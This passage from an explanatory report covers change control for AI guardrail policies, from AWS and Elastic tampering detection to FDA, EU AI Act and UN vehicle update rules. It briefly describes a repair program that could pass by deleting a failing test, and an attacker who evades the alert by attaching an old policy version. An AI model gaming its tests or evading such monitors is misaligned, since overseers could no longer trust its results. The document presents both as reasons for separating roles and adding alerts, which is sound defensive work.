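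Microsoft produced all these figures from synthetic cases and presents them as an illustration of the method. Developers can run the same tests automatically whenever they change the code. ASSERT can find missing enforcement that neither a solver nor AWS's scenarios would reveal, but only in the conversations it generates.

### Why different people should propose, check and approve a change

A program that repairs a policy until its tests pass shouldn't also control the tests or decide whether to accept the result. If it could edit the tests, it could pass by deleting the one that failed. Even if it leaves the tests alone, its repair can pass all of them and still be wrong, as in the parental leave example, so somebody has to compare the repair with what the company intended. The person who requested the change may be a poor reviewer, because they will look first at the case they wanted to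 fix.

In AWS's system, the program suggests a policy change and the user commits it. A person must review changes made on screen, but a second person doesn't have to. In AWS's walkthrough, the same user starts the repair, accepts it and creates the new version. A script can also commit the proposed policy through AWS's programming interface without anyone opening the review screen. The separation therefore depends on which people and programs have permission to do each step.

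For the email agent, the company could let any developer edit the draft, have a separate system run the solver query and the tests, and let only a security officer create and attach versions. The email agent needs permission only to use the policy. In AWS's *Permissions for Automated Reasoning policies with ApplyGuardrail*, the permission names one version, so to put a different version into use, somebody would have to change the permission as well as attach the new version.

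### Detecting unauthorized changes

Somebody who steals an administrator's credentials can bypass all these checks. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Automated Reasoning Safety Policy Tampering* describes a detection rule for this case that searches AWS's activity logs every five minutes for successful requests to delete a policy, update its definition, or change its annotations (corrections that AWS applies to the policy). An investigator then checks who made the request, whether it matches an approved change, and whether it loosened the policy. If nobody authorized it, the company restores the earlier definition and replaces any stolen credentials.

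The rule raises an alert when someone edits the policy. Editing the draft doesn't affect a guardrail that uses a numbered version, so the alert can arrive before any harm occurs. The rule wouldn't detect an attacker who attaches an old, weaker version to the guardrail, because attaching a version doesn't edit the policy. Elastic advises investigators to look for guardrail changes after an alert, but a company would need a separate alert to detect guardrail changes made without a policy edit.

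The rule also can't distinguish a malicious edit from an authorized one. Routine maintenance and automatic deployments trigger it too, so someone has to match each alert with a change request. A company can add a simpler check by regularly comparing the hash of the live policy with the hash that the security officer approved. Neither method helps if an insider gets a bad change approved.

### Change control for medical devices

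In some industries, the law determines which updates need outside approval. In the US, the maker of a medical device must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorize specific future changes when it reviews the device.

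Caption Guidance, which uses AI to help medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of software whose maker used a plan to cover future modifications. The FDA authorized the software in February 2020 and mentioned the maker's plan in its 2021 action plan for AI medical software. A plan for this kind of software might cover retraining on more images or support for additional makes of ultrasound machine.

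FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and states whether it will be automatic, how often it will happen and whether every device will get it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and has four components:

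| Component | What the maker has to specify |
|---|---|
| Data management | How it will handle the data for developing and testing the change |
| Retraining | How it will retrain the model |
| Performance evaluation | The tests, the analysis and the results needed for release |
| Update procedures | How it will install the update, inform users and, where applicable, monitor real-world performance |

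The maker has to set the acceptance criteria before making the change. Baumhardt (2025) writes in *Small Change* that a plan should also cover what users have to do, the timing of the update and the share of installed devices that will receive it.

The maker can release a change without a new application only if the plan lists the change and the maker follows the protocol. Suppose the maker retrains the ultrasound software as planned, but the new version misses the accuracy target. Releasing it anyway would deviate from the plan and probably require a new application. Lowering the target would generally need FDA review too, because it changes the plan. If a company deviates without authorization, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing devices.

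The maker must keep the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, along with records of each change and its approval. If it later applies for a different change, it should summarize the updates made under the plan.

Another provision prevents small updates from gradually shifting the standard. One route to market requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison uses the version the FDA reviewed before those changes. A later version can serve as the standard only after the FDA clears it in a new application.

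The guidance isn't legally binding, although some of the requirements it describes are. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains which modifications still require a new application.

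### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

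Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the original assessment covered monthly retraining and described how the software would stay within the requirements, the retraining isn't a substantial modification. If the company adapts the software to decide which employees to dismiss, the software's purpose changes and it needs a new assessment. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a new assessment may not involve an outside reviewer.

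The Act also treats a customer as the provider if the customer substantially modifies a high-risk system and it remains high-risk. The provider must keep the technical documentation, including any planned changes, for ten years after the system goes on the market. It must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act generally covers systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, so an update can bring an older system under its rules.

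### Vehicle software under UN Regulation No. 156

UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) covers software updates to vehicles, whether or not the software uses AI. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the processes it uses to prepare and release updates. The certificate lasts up to three years.

Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any officially approved system in the vehicle, such as the brakes or steering. It must also check which other systems depend on the updated one and whether the update suits each vehicle's configuration. If the update affects compliance with the approval, the manufacturer must go to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require more tests. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update under its certified process.

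The manufacturer must record the purpose of each update, the systems it affects, the software versions before and after it, the vehicles that should receive it, and confirmation that it passed its tests. An identification number links the software on a vehicle to the approval that covers it.

If an over-the-air update fails or stops partway through installation, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly.

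| Rules | Changes that need a new assessment | Changes cleared in advance | Main evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plans | Significant changes outside the plan or its protocol | Specific changes listed in the plan | Test results, changes and approvals |
| EU AI Act | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and changes of purpose | Changes covered by the first assessment | Technical documentation and logs |
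| UN Regulation No. 156 | Changes that affect an official approval | None individually, because the authority certifies the process | Software versions, affected systems and tests |

None of these regimes automatically exempts an update that only narrows what a system does. This makes sense for products that have to act. A patient monitor updated to sound its alarm in fewer situations does nothing new, but it might miss an emergency.

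### A procedure for one update

These practices can be combined with the methods from earlier sections. For the email agent's approved-mail update, which allows confidential messages to outsiders with approval, the procedure would be:

1. Classify the change. Comparing the allowed sets shows an expansion that adds only event 7. For a regulated product, the team would also check whether an authorized plan covers the change.
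2. Find the affected constraints. The policy must still refuse event 8, and the parser must now record approvals correctly.
3. Choose the evidence. The solver can check the new policy completely. The team can reuse the parser's test results for confidential data but needs a new test for false approvals.
4. Get approval from somebody who didn't write the change. That person should see the hash, the test results and the list of events whose decisions change.
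5. Release the update in stages.
6. Monitor it. The team reviews messages that the agent sends as event 7 and sets alerts for changes to the policy or to the version in use.
7. Roll back if necessary. Returning to version 1 only removes event 7, so it is a narrowing as long as nothing else has changed.

Releasing the update to a few people first limits the harm, but it also limits what the team can learn. In the earlier example, staff tried to send 200 confidential documents a week to outsiders without approval. Suppose the parser records a false approval for 1% of them. If only 5% of the staff have the update, the agent handles about 10 such attempts a week, and the chance of seeing even one leak in four weeks is

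1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

A month without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe. The team can learn more by first running the new policy on everyone's mail without acting on its decisions, which engineers call a shadow test. In four weeks, the test would process about 800 such attempts and reveal about eight false approvals, provided somebody reviews every message that the new policy would release and the old one refused. The old policy would still stop all of them. A shadow test can't show how the agent or its users would respond to the new decisions, so a small release is still useful afterwards.

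The evidence for the individual steps varies widely:

| Step | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Classify the change | Exact comparisons for some policy languages, but none for changes to a language model |
| Find the affected constraints | Proofs for particular kinds of edit, but no guarantee that anyone has written down every constraint |
| Prove, reuse or test | Proofs and exhaustive checks for rules and small networks, and measured error rates for language models |
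| Approve | Experiments that assume a careful reviewer, with no measure of how often real reviewers miss a bad change |
| Release in stages, monitor and roll back | Established practice, with no figures from AWS, Microsoft, Elastic or the FDA on how many bad updates these steps catch |

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows that a company can reverse a release within days, but one case doesn't show how often monitoring catches a problem in time. A team can test its own process by planting faulty updates, such as the external-mail update, in a copy of the system and counting how many get past the solver, the tests and the reviewer. It can also measure how long monitoring takes to detect the ones that get through.
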